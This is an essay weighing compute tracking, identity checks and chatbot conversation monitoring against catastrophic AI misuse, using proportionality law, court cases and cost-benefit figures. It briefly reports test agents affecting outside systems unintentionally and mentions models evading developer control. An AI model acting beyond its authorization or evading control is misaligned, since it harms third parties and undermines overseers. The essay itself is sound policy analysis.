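# Whether the risk of catastrophic AI misuse justifies surveillance, identity checks and compute monitoring

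## The threat and the monitoring proposed against it

Advanced AI systems can write software, explain laboratory procedures and carry out long tasks. Some researchers, companies and governments fear that a small group of people will one day use such a system to kill thousands or disable a country's essential services. To prevent this, they have proposed tracking the chips that AI needs, or checking who rents computing power, who uses AI models, or what people type into them. Critics reply that these measures would intrude on a great many people to stop an event that may never happen. The dispute is about proportionality, which requires that the protection a measure gives justify its intrusion.

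In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to enable more people to carry out attacks, and they listed monitoring AI-relevant resources among the policy ideas that deserved research. Recent assessments are more urgent. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". These assessments describe risks that experts cannot rule out rather than recorded attacks. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much material barriers still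 hold back a person who has the knowledge.

### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a national scale. The main cases are biological or chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, telephone networks and the systems that move money between banks.

California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets numerical thresholds for a closely related idea, "catastrophic risk". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, the term covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The property threshold is low for damage on a national scale, because a billion-dollar loss would ruin many companies but barely show in a large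 country's accounts. The law excludes information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion reflects the idea of uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to do harm. A chatbot that repeats a library textbook gives very little uplift, even if the content is alarming.

The California definition covers a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Only the passage on weapons plainly describes misuse. On a literal reading, a hacker who steers a model step by step through an attack on a power grid falls outside the definition, because a human is supervising. Yet attacks steered by humans were the usual pattern in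 the evidence up to December 2025 that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. In the most automated intrusion they describe, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in at the critical decisions.

Everyday crime should be considered separately from catastrophic misuse. Criminals use AI to write phishing messages, clone voices and fake intimate images. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, cites FBI records of campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials. Such crimes are frequent, and each does limited harm. Because they leave victims and complaints, investigators can at least try to count cases before and after a new measure to see whether it helped. There is no such series of cases for catastrophic attacks, and the number of voice scams is a poor guide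 to the chance of an engineered epidemic. Existing risk categories do not always separate the two. The World Internet Conference, for example, groups fraud with access to dangerous knowledge under misuse and crime, then lists the spread of dangerous capabilities again under catastrophic risks.

AI agents that act without authorization are a different problem. An agent is a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human help. The World Internet Conference notes that in 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic affected real outside systems without anyone intending it. Identity checks on customers would have found no culprit, and the developers running the tests are the ones who can prevent a repeat. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a single category for mass harm from malicious people, from misaligned AI systems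 (those whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend) and from plain system failure. High concern about that category is therefore weak evidence for monitoring users. If a person deliberately uses an agent to attack a water system, that is still misuse, however autonomous the agent is.

Governments also restrict AI chips to hold back rival states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes US export controls largely in these terms. A US rule of November 2026 on renting out advanced chips, summarized in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), selects companies by the country of their headquarters. The rule may serve its own purpose well, but it has little bearing on a small group planning an attack with a commercial chatbot. State-sponsored hackers raise both concerns, since a large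 enough attack by them on hospitals or power stations would be catastrophic misuse, but denying chips to a whole country's industry needs a separate justification.

### The points of monitoring

The proposals differ in who watches, in what the watcher sees, and above all in how many people come under observation.

Of the places where AI use could be monitored, chips and data centres are the furthest from the individual user. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips. The total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips suit regulators because they are physical and can be found, counted and withheld, while data and algorithms are easily copied. A government agency would monitor compute through a registry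 of chips or compulsory reports on large training runs. It would see quantities, locations and owners, but would not need to see what anyone typed. Few organizations would be affected. California's law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it reaches about five to eight companies. This approach can miss small specialized models. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

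The next proposal is to monitor cloud customers. Most AI developers rent their chips, and outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market, so these three companies could do much of the monitoring on a government's behalf. They would use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which require a company to verify who a customer is and, often, what they intend to do. Banks do this when they ask a new customer for a passport and perhaps for the source of the money. A cloud company would learn its customer's name, owners and volume of computing, and would report large or suspicious cases. Depending on the threshold, the checks would affect start-ups, universities and research laboratories, but not people who only use a chatbot, since they rent no chips. Sastry and colleagues also discuss checks on the kind of work that rented chips perform, with techniques to keep the data hidden. They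 warn that poorly designed schemes could expose personal information and trade secrets.

AI companies can check the identity of people who use their finished models, as banks do with their customers. In April 2025, OpenAI announced an ID check for organizations that want its most advanced models. It said that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. A year later, Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for a government ID and a live selfie, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026) reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic also reserves its less restricted cybersecurity tools for applicants who pass a verification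 programme. The company or a contractor it hires sees the user's document and face. The check establishes who someone is but reveals little about what they want. How many people it affects depends on what triggers it, which could be a request for one hazardous capability or simply opening an account.

Monitoring the content of conversations goes further into private life, because people tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and quarrels. The developer's software scans messages for signs of activity such as weapons work. Employees may review what the software flags, and the developer may report serious cases to the police. Monitoring can also cover past conversations through data retention, which means keeping records of use for a set time so that someone can search them later. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and a general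 scan would cover every user of the services that adopted it. It would flag some harmless people or actions as dangerous. These errors are called false positives, and one example is a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a virus.

Such scans do not cover people who run open-weight models at home. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training, so anyone with the hardware can run it unobserved. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. They also say that these models benefit research and business, particularly for people with few resources.

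The widest form of monitoring covers the general population, including people who have never used an AI system. Police or intelligence agencies would watch messages, purchases and movements, and use AI to sort the records. Brundage and colleagues count privacy-eliminating surveillance among the malicious uses of AI, so by their definition this remedy could itself be a malicious use. Such monitoring would also flag mostly innocent people, because the base rate of attackers, meaning their share of the population, is so low. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people in a country of 100 million are planning a mass attack, and that a screening system wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand. The police would receive about 100,000 innocent names and, at best, ten guilty ones.

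### The case on each side

Supporters of monitoring begin with the harm a single successful attack could do. Societies mostly learn safety from accidents: after a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the next plane. A contagious pathogen would not allow this, because it would keep spreading after its release and no later reform could bring back the dead. Defenders would have to stop every attempt, and threats of punishment do little to deter people who expect to die in the attack. Protection therefore has to be in place before the first attack, when there are no statistics to prove the need for it. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks arrives, so a government that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed. Supporters can add that the lighter measures are familiar, since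 people already show a passport to open an account or board a plane, and most put up with it. An AI developer may also be the only party able to detect a plot while the plotter is still just asking questions.

Opponents can accept all of this about the attack and still doubt the monitoring. It is certain to burden innocent people every day, while its benefit depends on five conditions. The plotters must need AI, choose a monitored model and write something that gives them away. A reviewer must then recognize it among the false alarms, and the police must act in time. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of holding, monitoring would stop about one plot in 32. These figures are invented, and a supporter would answer that stopping even one plot in 32 could be worth a great deal. But the second condition is hard to meet, since a careful attacker can switch to an open-weight model,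 leaving careless attackers and innocent users under observation. Bengio and colleagues also describe the other side of the evidence dilemma, which is that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Monitoring also gives the people who conduct it knowledge and power that they can use against anyone. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the dangers of controlling compute, although they argue for such control.

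The two sides are often arguing about different measures. The objection that monitoring burdens everyone has little force against a register of chips owned by a handful of companies. The fact that an attack can't be undone supports reading private messages only to the extent that doing so would stop an attack. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar line within their own proposals, recommending that governments limit themselves to industrial-scale computing and leave small users alone.

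## How a proportionality test works

Courts across Europe, and in countries such as Canada and Israel, judge intrusive state powers in four steps. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning it advances that aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive measure would give the same protection. Finally, the protection must be worth the intrusion, a comparison lawyers call balance. A measure that fails any step is unlawful.

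Suppose a parliament fears an engineered virus and orders every chatbot company to log all questions about biology. Each company must keep every question under the user's name for two years, and the police may search the log.

### A biology log in four steps

Preventing mass killing is a legitimate aim, and governments rarely lose at this step. The wording of the aim still matters, because judges use it in the rest of the test. If a statute's stated aim is "preventing biological attacks", a police search of the log for people seeking illegal abortions falls outside it, whereas almost any search would fit an aim of "public safety".

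The bar for suitability is low, since judges generally ask only that a measure contribute something to its aim. After an attack, detectives could search the log for someone who had asked a commercial chatbot how to culture a pathogen, but they would miss a plotter who ran an open-weight model at home. That gap weakens the case for the log but probably doesn't defeat it at this step. The log would fail only if it were useless, for example if it held so many homework questions that investigators couldn't find anything.

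At the necessity step, opponents propose milder measures. The company could log only questions about making or altering a short list of dangerous pathogens, or keep questions for only 30 days. The chatbot could refuse such questions and log nothing. Firms that sell synthetic DNA could check their customers, which would not affect chatbot users. The government would reply that a plotter can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and that only a full log would reveal the pattern. This reply has some force, because on a strict reading an alternative counts only if it protects equally well. If the narrow log gave 95% of the protection for 1% of the intrusion, the full log would still be necessary on that reading, because nothing milder would achieve the last 5%.

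The balance step deals with that last 5%. The government can count only the reduction in risk that the full log adds to what the narrow one would achieve, not the full harm of an epidemic. That reduction has to be weighed against the effect on everyone whose questions the log holds. In a country of 100 million where one person in five asks a chatbot about biology in a given year, that is 20 million people. Biology includes pregnancy, infections and inherited disease, so much of the log would effectively be medical records, and some people would stop asking. On these assumptions, the log should fail the test. A version limited to listed pathogens, kept for 30 days and opened only with a judge's approval might well pass.

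### Grave but unspecific threats in European courts

The invented parliament knows of no plot but fears that someone will attempt one. European judges have repeatedly heard cases about threats of this kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have reached different conclusions.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until someone activated them. In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, they collected records on about five million people from universities, residents' registers and the national register of foreigners. They filtered the records for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries. The search found no sleepers. A Moroccan student challenged it in court, and in April 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favour.

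The German judges accepted that such dragnet searches could be suitable and necessary, and they decided the case at the balancing stage. They reasoned that the greater the threatened harm, the less probability the state has to show, but that it must always show a sufficient one. The police needed a concrete danger, meaning facts that made harm to life or to the security of the state sufficiently likely, such as signs that people in Germany were preparing an attack. A general threat of the kind that had existed since 2001 was not enough. Under this rule the biology log would fail, because "experts cannot rule it out" describes a general threat. Intelligence that a particular group had obtained virus samples could justify a search. But such facts may surface too late, or never. Judge Evelyn Haas, dissenting, thought the majority had overrated the intrusion and left the state too weakly defended,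 a concern that is stronger for a contagious pathogen than for a bomb.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The judges found the aim legitimate and the measure suitable, even though it did not cover some ways of communicating. The open-weight gap would therefore probably not make the biology log fail the suitability step. The directive failed because it went beyond what was strictly necessary. It covered practically the whole European population without requiring any link between the people recorded and a serious crime, and it let authorities consult the data without prior approval from a court or independent body. The judges noted in its favour that it did not cover the content of messages. The biology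 log would record content, so it would be harder to justify on that point.

Six years later, in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the same court confirmed that a state may not order blanket retention of such data to fight crime, even serious crime. But a state may order it for a limited period if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or independent body must be able to review the order, and the state may renew it while the threat lasts. The government need not name a suspect or a target, but the threat must be more than hypothetical. In a 2022 judgment arising from an Irish murder case, the court explained that a foreseeable threat presupposes sufficiently concrete circumstances. It is unclear whether a laboratory's warning that its new model might help novices build a weapon would meet that standard. The 2020 judgment also lets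 states require records that merely identify a service's users, for everyone, which supports identity checks more than it supports logging users' questions.

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate body that applies the European Convention on Human Rights, was less strict about the threat a state must show and stricter about the controls. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021) it considered Britain's practice of intercepting communications in bulk and searching them for intelligence. The judges gave states wide discretion to decide whether they need bulk interception against threats they have not yet identified. In return, they required that an independent body authorize the operation, that officials assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and that an independent reviewer be able to check afterwards. Britain lost because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants,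 the applications did not state the categories of search terms, and staff could search for a named person without prior internal approval.

A government with only a general fear of engineered viruses would therefore lose under the German rule. It would need firmer evidence and an expiry date to satisfy the EU's judges, while a well-supervised system might satisfy the human rights court. The German rule protects people best against a permanent state of alarm, but it gives a government little room to search for a first attacker it knows nothing about.

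### The American route

American judges don't follow the four steps. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so judges first decide whether the government carried out a search, and then whether it was reasonable. If there was no search, the amendment offers no protection, even if the measure takes away a lot of privacy for little gain in safety.

For decades, the third-party doctrine kept most records that companies hold about their customers outside the protection of the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily handed them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials. Read literally, the doctrine also covers every question anyone types into a company's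 chatbot.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court limited police access to phone location records. It held that the police had carried out a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's mobile had connected to. The court stressed how much such records reveal and how little choice people have about creating them. It did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

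The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had no suspect in a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres. Google had this data from Location History, an optional service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The police obtained anonymous data on 19 devices, then fuller data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the service on. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, rejected both arguments. She wrote that a brief look can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not surrender private information "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone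 users do".

It is still unclear whether the ruling protects chatbot conversations. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though a company stores them. A saved chat looks similar, since its author can reread and delete it. But the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that welcomed the comparison, concedes that she made it in passing and that it is not yet law. Justice Alito's dissent said the third-party doctrine clearly covers Google searches, and Fallon, a lawyer who writes on data privacy, points out that Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected search records. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy adds that banks and telephones were indispensable in the 1970s too, which makes it hard to say why phone users now deserve more protection than Miller and Smith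 did. Justice Gorsuch offered a simpler test, which asks whether the data are the user's property. For chat histories, the answer would depend largely on the company's terms of service.

If reading the biology log is a search, the police would normally need a warrant. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the place searched holds evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the search precisely. The U.S. Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the Chatrie warrant met this standard. Justice Jackson thought its later stages did not. The police first sought the fuller data and the account details for all 19 devices, and they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A request to read everyone's biology questions, with no crime to investigate, would be much harder to justify. The severity of an epidemic would not lower the standard,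 because probable cause depends on the likelihood of finding evidence.

A government facing an unspecific threat would have to rely on one of two exceptions to the warrant requirement. The first covers emergencies so pressing that a search without a warrant is reasonable, and *Chatrie* left it intact. It suits a known, imminent plot rather than a permanent log. The second, the special-needs exception, covers searches whose main purpose goes beyond ordinary crime-fighting and for which a warrant would be impractical. Judges applying it weigh the public interest against the intrusion, much as European judges do at the balance step. In 1995 the Supreme Court used it to approve random drug tests for school athletes.

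The special-needs cases also divide over how concrete the danger must be. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for candidates for office because the state had shown no concrete danger. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it rejected roadblocks meant to find drugs because their purpose was ordinary law enforcement, but said that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. In *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), however, a federal appeals court upheld random bag searches on the New York subway without any specific threat to the city, partly because bombers had recently struck trains elsewhere. Supporters of the biology log could cite that case. But subway passengers could refuse the search by walking away, and the police looked only briefly for explosives. The log would hold millions of people's questions for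 two years, and if detectives used it for prosecutions, they would face the same objection as in Indianapolis, that the purpose was ordinary law enforcement.

### Does necessity do all the work?

Philosophers disagree about whether the balance step is needed. Kevin Macnish argued in *An Eye for an Eye* (2015) that surveillance must be proportionate to be justified. In *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* (2019), Thomsen defined proportionate surveillance as surveillance that brings about at least as much good as bad, but concluded that a theory of justified surveillance needs only a necessity condition.

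They also disagree about what should be weighed. Macnish listed 12 harms of surveillance, among them violations of privacy, stereotyping, loss of trust and the "chilling effect", in which people avoid harmless behaviour because someone may be watching. Thomsen finds the list ad hoc, because nothing connects the items or shows that the list is complete. A judge who added up "chilling effect", "behavioural uniformity" and "fear of control" might count one student's fear three times. Thomsen instead separates the effects of the watching itself, of the information it yields, and of what people do in response. For the biology log, these might be the cost of running it, a reviewer learning of someone's illness, and a police raid on an innocent microbiologist.

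Macnish counts only certain kinds of benefit, while Thomsen argues against restricting them. If the biology log happened to expose insurance fraud, that would count as a benefit under an unrestricted account. Courts side with Macnish, at least in form, because the legitimate-aim step ties a measure to its stated purpose. The restriction is sensible because without it, almost any large database would produce something that counts as a benefit.

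Thomsen's conclusion makes most sense if necessity means choosing the best available option. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full log does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, the narrow log does 9 of good and 2 of harm, and doing nothing does zero of each. The narrow log is best, with a surplus of 7. A separate balance step would add nothing, because any measure that does more harm than good is worse than doing nothing, so the necessity step already rules it out.

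The courts' necessity step is narrower than that, because it compares the full log only with measures that protect at least as well. The narrow log gives 9 units of protection rather than 10, and doing nothing gives none, so neither counts as an alternative. The full log therefore passes, and only the balance step can rule it out. A legislature could follow Thomsen and drop that step, but it would also have to widen the meaning of necessity. Thomsen still sees a practical use for proportionality as a coarse filter that removes hopeless proposals before anyone compares the alternatives in detail.

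### Analysis that no human reads

Supporters of monitoring often say that software, not people, would read users' conversations. If a program scans a million conversations and a person sees only one, the other 999,999 users may seem to have lost nothing. Macnish gives this view some support in later work, where he argues that people lose privacy only when someone accesses their information. On his account, an unread log may still be dangerous, but it has not yet violated anyone's privacy.

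*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) treats human inspection as a matter of degree. The report, written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, offers security agencies a set of questions for judging automated analysis of data they already hold. The questions cover six factors: the datasets, the results, human inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and timelines and resources. The framework includes fully automated systems, so it applies even when no person reads the data. It is based partly on interviews and focus groups with only 14 people, mostly practitioners, so it is better evidence of what agencies find workable than of what the public would accept.

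Under this framework, scanning the biology log has drawbacks even if no human reads it. Developers may need real conversations to train the scanner, and because its results are probabilities, it will produce false positives. Several modest systems can also add up to a serious intrusion. If the scanner's output fed a police database, which then fed a travel watchlist, assessing each system alone would miss their combined effect. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that agencies track such chains. They also note that a system that intrudes somewhat at first may reduce intrusion later. For instance, a well-trained filter could spare many users a human review.

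European judges also treat automated analysis as an intrusion, even if no person reads the data. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU court held that automated analysis of everyone's communications data interferes with their rights whatever happens to the data afterwards. It allowed such analysis only under a serious threat to national security, and it required a person to re-examine any match before the authorities acted on it. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights said the intrusion grows in stages, from collection through automated searching to an analyst reading the results. In the United States, the majority in *Chatrie* placed the search at the point when the police gained access to the data. Gorsuch would have found a search earlier, when the government compelled Google to go through its users' records.

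The staged approach fits the biology log best. A scan that deletes unflagged questions within seconds is a smaller intrusion than a two-year archive under users' names, even if nobody ever opens the archive. The scan is still an intrusion, because any user could be flagged by mistake and may hold back a question for fear of that. Human review intrudes further on the people whose questions are read, but it can also protect them, since a reviewer may recognize a nurse's question that the software wrongly flagged as part of a plot.

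## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against a certain cost

Judges who reach the balance step weigh protection against intrusion without putting numbers on either. Researchers who study security spending have tried to calculate the balance. Their method shows what a person must believe about a danger to support a given measure, though it can't supply missing facts.

### The break-even calculation

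Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use four quantities: the probability of a successful attack, the loss it would cause, the share of that risk a security measure removes, and the cost of the measure. A measure pays for itself if

annual probability × loss × share of risk removed > annual cost

Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% annual chance of a $100 billion loss, for example, is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Because nobody knows the true probability of a terrorist attack, Mueller and Stewart instead calculate how frequent attacks would have to be for a security measure to break even.

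They applied this to the extra $75 billion or so a year that the United States was spending on domestic counterterrorism a decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Assuming that this money halved the risk, they calculated that it would break even only if the country, with no defences at all, would have faced 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, or three on the scale of 11 September every four years. They counted 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the country in the 12 years after 2001, with 19 deaths. They concluded that the increase in spending was probably too large.

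The same method can also favour security spending. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk and the country would otherwise suffer one attack like 11 September every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart say that some readers will find this plausible. They also consider a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York that causes $5 trillion in losses. The full $75 billion would break even if the annual probability of that attack were only 3%. They think the true probability is very small, and their verdict on the spending depends partly on that judgement.

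Catastrophic misuse of AI is an extreme case too. The table uses the formula to show how likely an attack would have to be each year for a hypothetical monitoring programme costing $10 billion a year to break even.

| Loss from one attack | 5% of risk removed | 20% of risk removed | 50% of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | two attacks a year | 50% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 5% | 2% |
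| $20 trillion | 1% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

If the programme removes 20% of the risk, it breaks even when the annual probability of an attack causing $1 trillion in losses is 5%, or one attack every 20 years on average. For a $20 trillion loss, the break-even probability is 0.25% a year, or one attack every 400 years. Mueller and Stewart value a life at $6 million to $7 million, so these losses are equivalent to roughly 150,000 and three million deaths.

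Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. The most uncertain input therefore matters most, and for a first attack that is usually the probability. Sensible people might put the annual probability at 1 in 100 or at 1 in 10,000. With a $20 trillion loss and a 20% reduction in risk, the higher estimate means the programme prevents $40 billion of expected harm a year, four times its cost. The lower estimate means it prevents $400 million, or four cents of harm for every dollar spent.

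The share of risk removed is also uncertain, but investigators can do more to measure it. They can hire testers to pose as plotters and count how many evade the monitoring, either by getting past it or by switching to an open-weight model. As at the balance step, only the reduction beyond what existing defences achieve counts. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages, the cheapest measure, cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance cut it by only 15%.

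Two measures against the same attack can be compared by how much risk each removes per dollar, without estimating the attack's probability or the loss it would cause, because those are the same for both. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller examined a proposal to cut the air marshal budget by 75%, to $300 million a year, double the budget for training armed pilots to $44 million, and spend $13.5 million on second barriers for cockpits. People who disagree about the chance of another hijacking can still agree on whether this package is better value than the existing one.

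Government spending is only part of the total cost. The $75 billion left out privacy and time spent in airport queues. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, an earlier article by Mueller and Stewart, put the indirect costs of US security measures at $47 billion for 2009. That included $10 billion for passenger delays and $3 billion for extra road deaths among people who drove to avoid the airport.

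### The misuse-use tradeoff

A large part of the cost of restricting AI is the good that people can no longer do with it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use tradeoff and describe it with two ratios.

The value ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of legitimate use. It is the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a use. The targetedness ratio measures how well an intervention singles out misuse. Anderljung and Hazell divide the chance of catching a misuse by the chance of wrongly catching a legitimate use, then multiply the result by how far the intervention reduces the harm of the misuses it catches, relative to how far it reduces the value of the uses it catches. One sentence in their paper defines this ratio upside down,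 but in their formula a high number is good. If the product of the two ratios exceeds 1, the harm the intervention prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

Suppose chatbots' answers about biology are worth $100 billion a year to the public, and misuse of them carries the expected harm from the table, $50 billion a year (a 0.25% chance of a $20 trillion loss). The value ratio is then 0.5. Banning all such answers would stop every misuse and every legitimate use, so its targetedness ratio is 1. The product of the two ratios is 0.5, so the ban fails. A filter that blocks 20% of misuses and 2% of legitimate questions has a targetedness ratio of 10 and a product of 5. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm and loses $2 billion of value. If it blocked 10% of legitimate questions, it would only break even.

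Anderljung and Hazell admit that restrictions on what an AI system can do are often blunt, because its developer rarely knows the context of a request. They think such restrictions are justified when later remedies would fail, the harm is large and a targeted method exists. Their example is drug-design software, which two researchers used in 2021 to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules within hours by reversing a setting. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that the software would be less dangerous if people could use it only through its owner's servers, with a filter on the results and a log of who generated them.

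They regard measures that only make an output traceable as highly targeted, because such measures hardly affect legitimate use. This reasoning holds only if people keep asking the same questions once they know that someone keeps a record.

### Evidence of chilling effects

The best-known evidence on this point comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's mass collection of internet data. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether readers then avoided articles that might make them look suspicious. He used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a quantity before and after an event. Views of the sensitive articles fell at once, and their longer-term trend also worsened.

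Penney's sample covered 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security had identified as related to terrorism. According to Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, monthly views had risen from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before the disclosures. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, the Toronto research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that views fell by nearly 30%, and more steeply for topics that survey respondents considered especially private. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) notes that an earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a much smaller fall of 5%. That review praises Penney's care with his methods, but The Signpost is the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers and so not a neutral source.

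The study was challenged when the foundation that runs Wikipedia sued the NSA over "Upstream", a programme that tapped the internet's main cables. In *Salzberg Declaration* (2019), the statistician Salzberg objected that Penney could not show that the effect had lasted for years, and that nothing tied it to Upstream in particular, since the press was also reporting on other NSA programmes and on British surveillance. Penney answered in his *Second Penney Declaration* that Salzberg relied mainly on looking at graphs, which can mislead, whereas Penney had used formal tests. In his *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), Salzberg replied that adding the articles' page views together had produced spurious results, that the model left out relevant influences, and that page views after 2014 stayed at about their 2012 to 2014 level.

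The objection about Upstream matters less here than it did in court, since a fall in readership caused by surveillance news in general would still be a harm of surveillance. The doubt about duration is more serious. If readers come back within a year or two, the harm is temporary, whereas the protection might continue. The study also covers only one event, so anything else that changed in June 2013 could have contributed to the fall.

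The gap between 5% and 30% is enough to change a decision. Suppose the filter on the $100 billion of biology answers were replaced with a log that blocks nobody but also prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year. If people held back 5% of their questions, the public would lose about $5 billion and the log would be worth having. If they held back 30%, the public would lose $30 billion and it would not. This assumes that the missing questions are worth as much as the others, which neither study measured. A person who skips an article on car bombs may lose very little, while a patient who doesn't ask about an infection could lose a great deal.

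### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If surveillance prevented the collapse of civilization, the losses it caused would hardly matter. Bostrom (2019) makes the strongest version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colours or being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

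Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Other scientists would have rediscovered the method, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and they could not have removed glass and metal from the world. Among millions of people able to build a bomb, some would have done so out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, and they would have destroyed one city after another.

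Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, no global institution can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

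Deterrence cannot stop an attacker who expects to die from using easy nukes, and persuasion would have to reach every member of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom concludes that a government would need preventive policing, the ability to notice and intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what each person is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks there is a case for building the capacity early and leaving it mostly unused, because no government could build such a system in the days or weeks after a dangerous discovery.

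Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that surveillance could protect despots and make people timid, and he does not judge whether the arguments for it outweigh those against. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as tracking key biological materials and requiring biotech suppliers to check their customers.

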